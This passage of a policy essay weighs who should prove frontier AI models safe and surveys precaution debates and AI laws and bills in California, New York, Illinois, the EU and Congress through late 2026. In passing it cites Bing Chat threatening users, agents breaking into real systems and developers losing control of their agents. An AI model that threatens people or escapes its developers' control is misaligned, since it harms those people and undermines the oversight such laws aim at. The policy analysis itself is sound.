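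This is a reason to criticize safety policies that add protections only after a test shows a dangerous ability. Under such a policy, the developer can carry on after a test that finds nothing, even if the test was poor. Anyone who suspects danger has to produce the evidence, even though the developer has the model, the computers and the records. The developer also gains nothing by looking harder. If the developer had to show safety instead, a weak test would delay the launch, and the developer would have a reason to pay for a better one.

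The criticism doesn't apply to every company policy. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that its model had the dangerous ability they guard against, so uncertainty counted against launching without them. But Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had ruled the ability out, and putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if the developer also decides whether that burden has been met.

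### Three objections

A reactor designer has to show that a meltdown is rare enough, not that it is impossible. Critics of such rules often object that nobody can prove a negative, but taken literally this is no obstacle. However, reactor designers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves whose behaviour they understand, while AI developers have no comparable set of well-understood components. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, there were few formal guarantees of safety for advanced models, and research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models, and the supporters who would welcome that should defend the limit as a ban.

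Another objection is that requiring safety cases would favor established companies. A safety case that costs $5 million adds half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 50 percent to a $10 million one. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's first major AI safety bill warned that a fixed threshold could cover routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models with worrying abilities.

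Large companies can also benefit from weakening the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. This suggests that leaving the burden of proof on the public can suit incumbents too, though the problem for small companies remains.

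In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this would forbid every option, because regulation and inaction have risks of their own. For example, the principle would also forbid the company from holding back the mail agent, because tired employees would go on answering customers by hand, and nobody has shown that they won't attach the wrong customer's file.

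The objection defeats the strong principle but not the case against the agent. The loss ratio compares the loss from launching with the loss from holding back, so it can't rule out both. A weaker form of precaution also withstands the objection. In this form, people choose a default while they know too little to estimate the risk, and state what evidence would change that default. Meta's rule that an agent with all three risky properties must work under supervision is such a default.

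### How much evidence a law needs

Similar disagreements arise over whether governments should regulate AI before anyone has demonstrated the harm. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. Supporters of this approach also want to know the marginal risk, which is how much danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or ordinary software. The uplift trials in biology measure this. If policymakers don't know the marginal risk, they may pass a law that burdens AI developers but hardly reduces the danger.

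Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented danger leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, so they were not strong evidence of safety.

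The paper's most pointed argument concerns tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with similar statements from opponents of climate policy and AI regulation. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the seventeen researchers had business affiliations that the original article did not disclose.

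Undisclosed interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it seems. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was resisting existing evidence rather than asking for evidence nobody had yet. The ozone layer is a better precedent, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look. But listing only the warnings that came true makes early action look wiser than it is, so the list should also include warnings that didn't, such as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2.

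Casper and colleagues make their best case by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release, while a process rule governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing information.

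They propose fifteen such rules, including risk assessments by outsiders, plans for shutting systems down and protection for whistleblowers. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen aims and the United States one. The paper also explains that voluntary disclosure is likely to fall short because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, in case a claimant later uses the document in court. A law that makes companies liable for harm without requiring them to keep records could therefore leave the public knowing less.

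The two camps largely agree on process rules. By 2025, leading supporters of evidence-based policy were themselves warning that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty. They also called on governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

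The decision rule helps explain this agreement. A precaution that imposes little burden has a high loss ratio, so a small chance of danger justifies it, whereas blocking a valuable model requires much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues call the drawback of a registration rule practically negligible, which seems fair for a form that takes an afternoon but is less obviously true of a yearly outside assessment. The camps still disagree about what to do while the evidence is being gathered. If a model could cause irreversible harm on its first day of use, a report on its risks helps only if somebody can stop the launch.

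### From a veto to published promises

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than a reporting rule by requiring developers of the largest models to take precautions against critical harm and barring them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues record that Newsom wanted an approach "based on empirical evidence and science", and that several members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, gives a somewhat different emphasis, attributing the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

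Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a law meant to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims.

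New York enacted a similar law in late 2025 and has since amended it. Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits. In all three states, developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must therefore show what they do, but they don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before they launch it. They also largely set their own standard, so a developer that promises a weak test, runs it and finds nothing has complied with its framework.

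The Illinois audits only partly close this gap. An independent auditor will check each year whether the developer complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but a company can comply with the act and still have an unsafe model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a small sum for companies that spend far more on training a single model.

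The European Union asks developers for more justification before launch. Its AI Act covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can add models trained with less computation case by case because of their abilities. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to give the Commission's AI Office their reasons. This is close to affirmative safety in form, but signing is voluntary, and the developer proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, whereas Wasil and colleagues would have the regulator set them.

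### The proposals before Congress

The incidents of 2026 changed what American politicians were willing to propose. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. That month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent senators a letter citing the summer's incidents as grounds for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Senator Adam Schiff also pointed to developers losing control of their agents in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*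 (Schiff, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Congress has not passed any of them.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must do | Government power over a release |
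|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Take precautions, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No prior approval |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow its own safety framework | No prior approval |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted in late 2025, since amended | Much the same as in California | No prior approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | The same, with yearly outside audits from January 2028 | No prior approval |
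| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, alongside the binding AI Act | Judge the risks acceptable and report its reasons | No prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Before Congress | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Obtain approval before release | Must approve each advanced model first |

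The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since the summer. ARI complained that the original bill left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat, and that it would have overridden state laws immediately while its own oversight system took years to build. The revised bill lets the government block such a model, but if the evidence is unclear, the model launches unless an official finds enough reason to stop it. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff sponsors, instead requires approval, so the model stays off the market until an official is satisfied.

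The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer most clearly. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A new California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

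The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three federal bills with a Republican backer. Under the bill, government staff would test models inside the companies before internal use or release, which would cover the kind of internal agents that METR examined. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, UK AISI's finding that no model could solve its Cooling Tower network was out of date after about a month.

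Legislators acted after agents had broken into real systems, so these bills are a response to demonstrations at least as much as to architectural arguments. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence now looks easier to meet than it did in 2024. Congress also got its warning from incidents that did fairly little harm compared with the disasters the bills are meant to prevent, but a biological danger might not begin with a small accident.

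Requiring approval would also leave open how strong the proof must be. A regulator could demand a safety case with tested premises, or it could accept a certificate stating that a few hundred attacks had failed. In the second case, the developer would still have the burden of proof but could meet it with evidence as weak as the mail agent's first week of testing. Requiring testers to report how often they catch planted flaws would make it much harder to rely on such weak evidence.
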